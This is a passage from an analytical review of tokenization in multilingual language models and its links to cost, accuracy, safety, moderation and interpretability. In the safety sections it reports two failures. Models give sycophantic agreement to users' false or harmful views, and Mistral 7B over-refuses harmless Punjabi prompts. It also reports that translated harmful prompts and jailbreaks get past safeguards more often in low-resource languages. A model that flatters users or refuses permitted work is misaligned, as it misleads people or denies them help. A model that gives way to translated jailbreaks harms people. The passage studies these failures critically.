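Shravan's main result is that the tokenizer uses 26.7 percent fewer tokens than Tekken on Indian text. Compared with GPT-4o's tokenizer, about nine tenths of the gain across the 11 languages comes from Odia. The tokenizer is worse for speakers of the languages whose tokens were deleted. Korean lost all its tokens, so its syllable blocks are split into bytes, as Odia characters are with Tekken. Shravan calls the tokenizer a drop-in replacement, which is true for the software that prepares training text, but a model trained with GPT-4o's tokenizer would need further training to use it. Shravan did not train a model with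 the new tokenizer.

How much further training a model needs depends heavily on how the new vectors start. For each of 17 languages, *BuzzASR* (2026) replaced the tokenizer of an existing speech recognition model with one trained on that language alone. The best version kept the old vectors for shared tokens and started each new token's vector as the sum of the vectors for its old pieces. Its median character error rate was 7.4 percent, compared with 15.1 percent for random starting vectors. Adding the new tokens to the end of the old merge list was no better, at 15.7 percent, perhaps because the old merges run first, as with the Finnish word *aikaisemmin*.

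According to *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025), earlier research found that a language model with a replaced or heavily altered tokenizer needs extensive further training to avoid losing quality, and that the training takes longer the more tokens a developer adds. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) proposes a first step that needs less computation. It freezes the whole model except the vectors of the new tokens, and trains these until an early part of the network represents each stretch of text much as it did with the old tokenizer. Only the first quarter to third of the layers has to run during this step. Because the new vectors are trained to match the old model, the new model would probably still misread any word that the old one misread.

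Pagnoni and colleagues also converted Llama 3.1 into a byte model by putting its main layers inside BLT and training on another 220 billion tokens, about 1.5 percent of the 15 trillion in its original training. The converted model kept much of Llama's knowledge, scoring 63.7 percent on a broad knowledge test, against 66.3 for the original and 25.2 for a BLT trained from scratch for the same time. It lost much more on easy science questions, where its score fell from 83.4 to 66.6 percent.

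Alqahtani and colleagues point out that a developer pays for retraining once, whereas users pay for long sequences with every request. In the customer service bot example, the Odia bill on GPT-4o was about $3,000 a month. At the same price per token, BrahmicTokenizer-131K's saving on Odia would reduce it to roughly $1,800. One such customer's saving would not justify retraining a large model, but the combined savings of many customers might.

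### Equal cost or better understanding

Parity-aware BPE best isolates the effect of equal token counts because it changes only which pairs get merged. In the Southeast Asian comparison, its models scored 0.1 to 2.3 points below those with ordinary BPE on all five multilingual measures. In Foroutan and colleagues' tests on 22 languages, the milder version made no clear difference. So far, equal counts have lowered the relative cost for speakers of Khmer or Tamil without measurably improving how well a model understands them.

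One result suggests that fairer vocabularies may help more than the task scores show. Foroutan and colleagues also measured how well their models predicted new text, per byte. Models using ordinary BPE predicted a few languages much worse than the rest, and this gap largely disappeared with the parity-aware versions. Better prediction often comes before better performance on tasks, and models that score near chance may be too weak to show that improvement. The Southeast Asian tests also used only a few sentences at a time, so they could not measure the benefit of fitting more Burmese text into the same context window.

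MYTE's lead in translation cannot settle the question, because any of three things could have helped it. Its counts are nearly as equal as those of Parity-aware BPE, its codes follow morphemes, and its models did far more computation on the same text. The Telugu comparison of Unigram and BPE suggests that which pieces a model receives matters more than how many.

No tokenizer can make up for a lack of training text. Lee and colleagues trained their models on 100 million sentences, but only 9,998 of them were in Lao, which is very little for learning the vectors of new Lao tokens.

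## Safety when some languages are read less faithfully

Before releasing a model, developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with violence, and to answer harmless ones. This training works less well in languages with little text, known as low-resource languages. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the machine learning conference ICML, cites a 2024 test of GPT-4 in 19 languages. GPT-4 produced harmful content 1 percent of the time in English and 35 percent of the time in low-resource languages, including 38 percent in Igbo and 34 percent in Javanese. It also followed ordinary instructions almost always in English but only about 80 percent of the time in low-resource languages.

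Many of these languages need more tokens than English, and tokenization may contribute to safety failures because a model that misreads a harmful request may not recognize the harm. But languages with poor tokenization usually get little safety training too. The safety studies that discuss tokenization mostly compare existing models, which makes it hard to separate the two effects.

### The size of the gap

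GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Lucas and colleagues ask for an independent replication of the 35 percent figure. (They open the paper by attributing such behaviour to GPT-5, but the study they cite came out before GPT-5 did.) Newer tests find gaps that are smaller or less uniform. According to *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), harmful prompts translated from English got past the safeguards of Olmo, Gemma and two Apertus models 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the originals did, but Llama was most vulnerable in English. In the tests described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), where human annotators made the final judgments, safeguards tended to be only slightly weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around them.

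The most alarming recent figures come from a very small test in *LSR* (Faruna, 2026), where Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90 percent of harmful requests in English, 55 percent in Yoruba, 50 percent in Igbo, 40 percent in Hausa and 35 percent in Igala. There were only 14 requests per language, so one answer moves a score by 7 points, which is more than the difference between Hausa and Igala. The program that counted refusals looked for English phrases such as "I can't", so it could miss a refusal written in Hausa. The English requests were also blunt, while the others were wrapped in stories or cultural settings, so the framing changed along with the language. The drop is probably real, since it agrees with larger studies, but its size is uncertain.

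Average safety scores over many languages can hide a severe failure in one of them. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed harmlessness scores for four older models in up to ten languages. Vicuna, an open model from 2023, averaged 69 out of 100 but scored 18 in Bengali. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM 2 (85.6 against 82.2) but a lower score in its worst language (62.6 against 70.1).

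These failures persist partly because few researchers look for them. Yong and colleagues surveyed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 at the main conferences and workshops on language processing. English appeared about ten times as often as Chinese, the next most studied language. In 2024, 118 safety papers covered only English and 35 covered any other language. Half of the English-only papers in the survey never named the language they studied. Lucas and colleagues searched more widely and classed 189 of 207 studies as English-only or dominated by English.

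Developers' reports show a similar imbalance. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 top-ranked models with published reports. Twenty supported many languages, but only five reports described safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) in more than one language.

### Before and after safety training

Lucas and colleagues cite a comparison in which Llama 2, before safety training, responded harmfully at similar rates in high-resource and low-resource languages, 77.4 and 80.4 percent. After safety training, the rates were 35.6 and 57.0 percent. The tokenizer was the same at both stages, so poor tokenization did not make the original model much more harmful in low-resource languages. If it contributes to the gap, it does so by limiting how well safety training carries over to those languages.

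Lucas and colleagues blame the reward model, a second model whose scores train the main model to give better answers. Reward models picked the better of two answers 63 to 66 percent of the time in high-resource languages but 49 to 50 percent in low-resource ones. That is no better than guessing, and training on random scores teaches a model nothing useful.

Lucas and colleagues argue that fragmented tokens make a model's answers less coherent but don't explain why reward models fail during training. The second claim is weak, because a reward model is itself a language model that reads tokens, and fragmentation could confuse it too. To their credit, they say the claim would be refuted if better tokenization alone closed the gap in reward-model accuracy.

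Their own experiment offers indirect evidence. They tested 20 safety classifiers, models that label text as harmful or harmless, on standard American English and 50 other dialects of English. Accuracy was 82.8 percent on the standard and averaged 67.1 percent across the dialects, a gap of almost 16 points within one language and one script. Dialect spellings may also produce unusual tokens, but further training on dialect examples, which normally doesn't change the tokenizer, nearly removed the overall gap. For six dialect communities, a smaller gap remained, and the classifiers missed harmful text 5.6 to 6.4 points more often.

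*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that in low-resource languages, models' internal vectors still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, yet the models often answered the harmful ones. This counts against the idea that the tokens hide what the user is asking for. However, the separation could rest on a crude cue, such as a single word for a weapon, so it does not prove that the models read the whole request correctly.

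Splitting words into many tokens can also distort measurements of a model's internal vectors. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which covers African languages, warns that severe fragmentation probably distorted its own measurements, particularly in Amharic. The paper acknowledges that its evidence is correlational. Models of the size it tested also had no explicit safety training in African languages, so its Amharic results reflect at least two causes, fragmentation and the lack of that training.

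Yong and colleagues point to studies in which training a model in one language to be less toxic carried over well to others, but training it to refuse harmful requests did not. Poor tokenization should interfere with both, so it can't be the whole explanation.

*Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) reports that safety training can fail to carry over when the same text is split into different tokens, so tokens do have some influence on safety. The finding concerns tokens that the tokenizer would not normally produce, so it does not show that the normal tokens of Amharic or Lao weaken refusals.

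### Agreeing with the user in 38 languages

The strongest claim that tokenization makes models less safe comes from Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's opinion even when that opinion is false or harmful. The study covers six open models, 38 languages and 33 topics, from diets to illegal activities, with 4,950 test items per language.

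Each item contains a user's message and two prewritten replies, one that agrees and one that disagrees or refuses. In one example, the user plans to evade taxes through an offshore company and asks whether taxation is basically theft. Shah and colleagues calculate which reply the model assigns a higher probability, without having it write anything, and count the item as sycophantic if it is the agreeing one. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic items.

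| Model | 19 well-covered languages | 14 less covered | 5 least covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3 | 46.6 | 55.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 |

In the five least covered languages (Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia), agreement was 11 to 36 points higher than in the well-covered languages. The gap was about as large on safety-critical topics as on neutral ones. For Qwen 2.5, it was 19.8 points on safety-critical topics and 18.2 on neutral ones.

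In general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, agreement was also higher in languages with more tokens per word. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, whose vocabularies Shah and colleagues describe as suited to Indian languages, showed almost no rise in the middle group, which is mostly Indian languages, but both got much worse in the least covered group. Shah and colleagues call this "causal evidence that safety alignment is intrinsically bound to vocabulary coverage".

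### Why the evidence is not causal

Shah and colleagues compared finished models without changing their tokenizers, so their study has the same confound between tokens per word and training data as the accuracy studies. Sarvam-M's good results in Indian languages could come from its vocabulary, its training text or its safety training, and the study doesn't show which.

The paper also reports that tokens per word and agreement did not vary together in Sarvam-M and Gemma 3, which contradicts the explanation that tokens per word drove agreement. If that explanation were right, the link should be clear in Sarvam-M, where both should be low in most Indian languages and high in Khmer and Lao.

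Tokens per word is also a poor measure for languages written without spaces between words, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, three of the five least covered languages. Shah and colleagues count the tokens between spaces, so a whole phrase may count as one word.

A regression in the paper gives only weak evidence that the writing system matters beyond the amount of training text. Adding language family and script to the group a language belongs to raised the share of variation explained by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the model. That share was bound to rise because 13 of the 18 scripts occur in only one of the 38 languages each, so the regression can fit those 13 languages perfectly by adjusting the value for each script. The regression does not include tokens per word.

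Translation quality may also differ between the groups. Shah and colleagues used three translation systems, and one of them, NLLB, translated 11 of the 14 less covered languages and none of the well-covered ones. Two volunteers per language checked the translations and gave the same rating 90 percent of the time, but this figure doesn't show how many translations they approved.

### A score that depends on the tokens

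The way Shah and colleagues score the replies raises a further problem. For a reply with tokens t₁ to t_N, the score is the average log-probability per token:

S = (log P(t₁) + log P(t₂) + … + log P(t_N)) / N

Dividing by N keeps longer replies from scoring lower just because they are longer. But N is the number of tokens, so the result depends on how the tokenizer splits each reply. Suppose a model gives the disagreeing reply about 55 times the probability of the agreeing one, with total natural log probabilities of, for example, −20 and −24. The table uses two invented tokenizers and assumes that each reply's total probability is the same with both.

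| | Agreeing reply | Disagreeing reply | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the whole reply | −24 | −20 | disagreeing |
| First tokenizer: number of tokens | 10 | 10 | |
| First tokenizer: average | −2.4 | −2.0 | disagreeing |
| Second tokenizer: number of tokens | 20 | 14 | |
| Second tokenizer: average | −1.2 | −1.4 | agreeing |

With the second tokenizer, the study would record this model as sycophantic even though the model still strongly prefers to disagree. If it had doubled the tokens in both replies, both averages would have halved and their order would have stayed the same. The problem arises only when the tokenizer splits one reply more heavily than the other, and it could favour either reply.

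The per-token average can be expected to favour agreement often, because an agreeing reply tends to repeat the user's words. In one published example, the user praises "strict authoritarian governments" over "messy democracies". The agreeing reply contains both phrases, while the disagreeing reply repeats only "centralized control". Language models are good at predicting words that have just appeared, and after the first token of a repeated word, the remaining tokens are nearly certain. A repeated word split into eight tokens therefore adds about seven very predictable tokens to the average, while one split into two adds one. This could make agreement appear to rise with tokens per word even in a model with no tendency to please the user.

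This explanation is a hypothesis, but researchers could check it easily because Shah and colleagues have released their data. They could compare the probabilities of whole replies, or divide by the number of characters instead of tokens. They could also score the same two replies after a user states the opposite opinion. A sycophantic model would then favor the other reply, but the preference would not change if it arose only because one reply is easier to predict.

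Guessing probably also explains some of the results. A model that understood nothing would choose the agreeing reply about half the time, and in the table of six models, each model's rate in the last column is closer to 50 percent than its rate in the first. A loss of understanding would also explain why the gap was similar for every topic. It would not explain why several models agreed more than 70 percent of the time on safety-critical topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, so something else is making them agree. The study is good evidence that these models are less dependable in poorly covered languages, but not that tokens are the reason.

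To test the role of tokens directly, researchers could train two models on the same text, one with ordinary BPE and one with Parity-aware BPE, and give both the same safety training. They could then compare how often each refuses harmful and harmless requests in Khmer. Fairer vocabularies might also introduce a risk. Alqahtani and colleagues recall "SolidGoldMagikarp", a token in GPT models that rarely appeared in training and triggered erratic behaviour. A developer who adds thousands of Lao tokens without adding Lao text could create more tokens like it.

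### IndicSafe and the wrong tokenizers

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), a benchmark from the same year, seems to point the other way. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri wrote 500 English prompts on subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics, and native speakers translated them into 12 South Asian languages. Ten models answered every prompt in every language, and GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. A model's 12 answers to the same prompt all received the same label only 12.8 percent of the time.

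That figure sounds worse than it is, because a single different label among the 12 counts as disagreement. If each answer had an independent 84 percent chance of receiving the most common label for its prompt, all 12 would match only about 12 percent of the time. The instructions also let GPT-4o label an appropriate refusal as either safe or a refusal, so some mismatches are harmless. GPT-4o's labels agreed only moderately with those of human annotators, with a kappa of 0.64, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

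Models failed both by giving unsafe answers and by refusing harmless prompts. Qwen1.5 gave unsafe answers 49.5 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for xAI's Grok-3. Mistral 7B refused 61.6 percent of the harmless prompts in Punjabi, which makes it much less useful to Punjabi speakers. Answers in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi were more often refusals or ambiguous, while answers in Hindi and Marathi were more often safe.

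Pattnayak and Chowdhuri then tested whether the tokenizers could be responsible by running 5,000 of the translated prompts through the tokenizers of IndicBERT and XLM-R, two multilingual models. They found no "unknown" tokens in any language and concluded that "script coverage is not the source of safety drift".

Neither tokenizer belongs to any of the ten models, so the check gives little evidence about the tokens those models received. The two tokenizers averaged 1.3 and 1.5 tokens per word, less than half the 3.1 that Shravan counted in Indian languages for GPT-4o's tokenizer. One of the ten models, GPT-4o Mini, also uses that tokenizer.

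Unknown tokens are also a poor test for fragmentation, because a tokenizer with byte fallback never needs them, however badly it fragments a language. The check does rule out a tokenizer having deleted part of the prompt, but only for two tokenizers that none of the ten models used. Counting tokens with the models' own tokenizers would be a better start, though it would still show only a correlation.

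### Filters and newly coined insults

Platforms also use separate programs to filter what people write, and these have to recognise new insults soon after they appear. Chinese is a useful test case because boundary errors should cause little trouble there.

*New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 974 Chinese terms that look harmless but have gained a toxic meaning. One is 安卓 (*ānzhuó*), "Android", which some people use to insult those they consider low-class. Another is 开盒 (*kāihé*), "open the box", which means digging up someone's private information. Cui and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services and a range of language models on 490 toxic sentences that contained such terms. They sorted the terms by whether Qwen2.5-7B, an older model, already knew them. The table gives the percentage of toxic sentences that each system caught.

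| System | All | Terms Qwen2.5-7B knew | Terms it did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu's moderation service | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Google's Perspective | 5.9 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Best of the five services (Alibaba) | 26.3 | 29.1 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4o | 55.8 | 56.9 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1 | 71.3 | 52.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.8 | 92.1 | 91.5 |
| SeTox without web search | 87.6 | 90.7 | 85.2 |
| SeTox | 92.9 | 91.7 | 94.1 |

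Cui and colleagues built the detector SeTox by training Qwen2.5-7B to pick out a suspicious term, look it up on the web and then judge the sentence. Most of its gain came from the training, which added about 25 points even without search. Search added another 5 points overall and 9 points on terms that the original model did not know. SeTox's published scores correspond to about 2 false alarms among 134 harmless sentences.

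The test probably overstates how well a detector that uses search works. Cui and colleagues included a term only if its toxic meaning appeared on the first page of Google results, so search could nearly always find it. A week-old insult that nobody has yet explained online would be harder to detect. Gemini 3 Flash came within about a point of SeTox without search, which suggests that a large, recent model needs search less.

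Most of the failures come from missing knowledge, as they did for the neologisms in KoAGE and CNeo-Bench. No tokenizer could help a filter trained without any examples of "Android" used as an insult. The model can also label a sentence correctly for the wrong reason. 深井冰 (*shēn jǐng bīng*), literally "ice deep underground", is a mocking respelling of the similar-sounding 神经病 (*shénjīngbìng*), "mentally ill". Without search, the trained model correctly flagged a sentence containing 深井冰 but explained the term as describing someone emotionally detached.

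One kind of error resembles a boundary error. In a sentence with the swear word 册那 followed by 操作 "play", SeTox missed the insult because it searched for 那操作, which joins the end of the swear word to the next word. But the model chose this search term itself, so the error does not show that the tokenizer cut in the wrong place. Such errors were also rare, since SeTox located more than 90 percent of the terms correctly.

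Korean speakers can disguise an insult by changing a single letter inside a syllable block. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) introduces KOTOX, a benchmark of toxic sentences with neutral and disguised versions, and notes that altered spelling makes toxic text substantially harder to detect. In one harmless example, 한국인 "Korean person" becomes 헌쿡인. A Korean reader still recognises the word, since only one vowel and one consonant have changed. A filter that reads individual letters (jamo) might cope better than one that reads whole blocks, as KOMBO did with typing errors, but KOMBO was tested on accidental errors, not disguised insults.

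### Myanmar in 2018

The best-known case of moderation failing in a poorly supported language predates today's language models. *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (Stecklow, 2018) reported that Reuters had found more than 1,000 posts, comments and pornographic images on Facebook attacking the Rohingya and other Muslims. Myanmar had about 18 million Facebook users at the time, and a United Nations investigator had said people were using the site to incite hatred against the Rohingya.

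A Facebook official told Reuters that the company's systems had difficulty interpreting Burmese script because of the way computers often rendered its fonts. The official was probably referring to Zawgyi, a font common in Myanmar at the time that used some of Unicode's Burmese codes for different characters, so the same sequence of codes could spell different text depending on the user's phone. This problem arises before a tokenizer splits the text, and Reuters does not attribute the failure to segmentation.

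Facebook also had few people who could read the posts. In an update quoted by Global Voices, the company said that it had more than 60 Myanmar language experts in June 2018 and would have at least 100 by the end of the year. It also said that it had proactively found 52 percent of the hate speech it removed in the second quarter. That figure covers only what Facebook removed, so it doesn't show how much hate speech the company missed.

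### Explanations that point at tokens

To check why a filter or a model made a decision, researchers often use attribution methods, which score each input token by its influence on the output. These scores are fairly easy to read in English, where a token is often a whole word. In Turkish, a token can combine a stem with a suffix that reverses its meaning. For example, Goldfish's token *duyma* in *duymadı* ("did not hear") contains both "hear" and the negation. If that token gets a high score, an auditor can't tell whether the model responded to "hear" or to the negation.

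In *Beyond the Token*, Yagiz and Horasan (2026) propose MAFEX, a method that transfers the scores from tokens to morphemes. For example, GPT-4o's tokenizer cuts *günümüze* "to our day" into gün+ümü+ze. Suppose these tokens have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. A simple rule, not necessarily the one in MAFEX, divides each token's score equally among its letters, then adds up the letters' scores within each morpheme.

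| Morpheme | Meaning | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gün | "day" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ümüz | "our" | 0.2 + half of 0.6 | 0.5 |
| e | "to" | half of 0.6 | 0.3 |

The token scores highlight ze, which is not a morpheme, while the new scores highlight "our". But any such rule divides the 0.6 by assumption, because the token scores don't distinguish between parts of a token. If the model was responding only to the final *e*, the new explanation is easier to read but still wrong.

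On four Turkish models, MAFEX's top choice reached an average F1 score of 91.25 percent, compared with 13.75 percent for standard token-based methods. The benchmark had only 20 items. The comparison may also favour MAFEX by design, because a token-based method cannot select a morpheme that the tokenizer has not separated. The result is good evidence that token scores are hard to interpret in Turkish, but weaker evidence that MAFEX identifies what the models use.

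No transfer is necessary if the tokens already follow morphemes. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) shows attributions for a model with such tokens on part-of-speech tagging. The highest scores consistently fell on endings such as *-ler* (plural), *-de* "in" and *-yor* (present tense), where a Turkish speaker would look to identify the part of speech. Tokenizers built around morphemes may therefore make models easier to inspect even where they do little to improve accuracy.

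Studies of bias have to combine the scores of several tokens into one score for the word, and the choice of method affects the result. *Bias Attribution in Filipino Language Models* (2025) gives the example *nakikipagtalik*, roughly "currently being intimate with someone", which can receive five separate bias scores, and takes their average. Like the sycophancy score, this average depends on the number of pieces. If one piece has a score of 0.5 and the others have 0, a word in two pieces gets 0.25 and a word in five pieces gets 0.1. Adding the scores would avoid this dilution but could make long words look more biased, because small scores would accumulate. A comparison of bias in Filipino and English should therefore report the results of both methods, along with the number of tokens per word.
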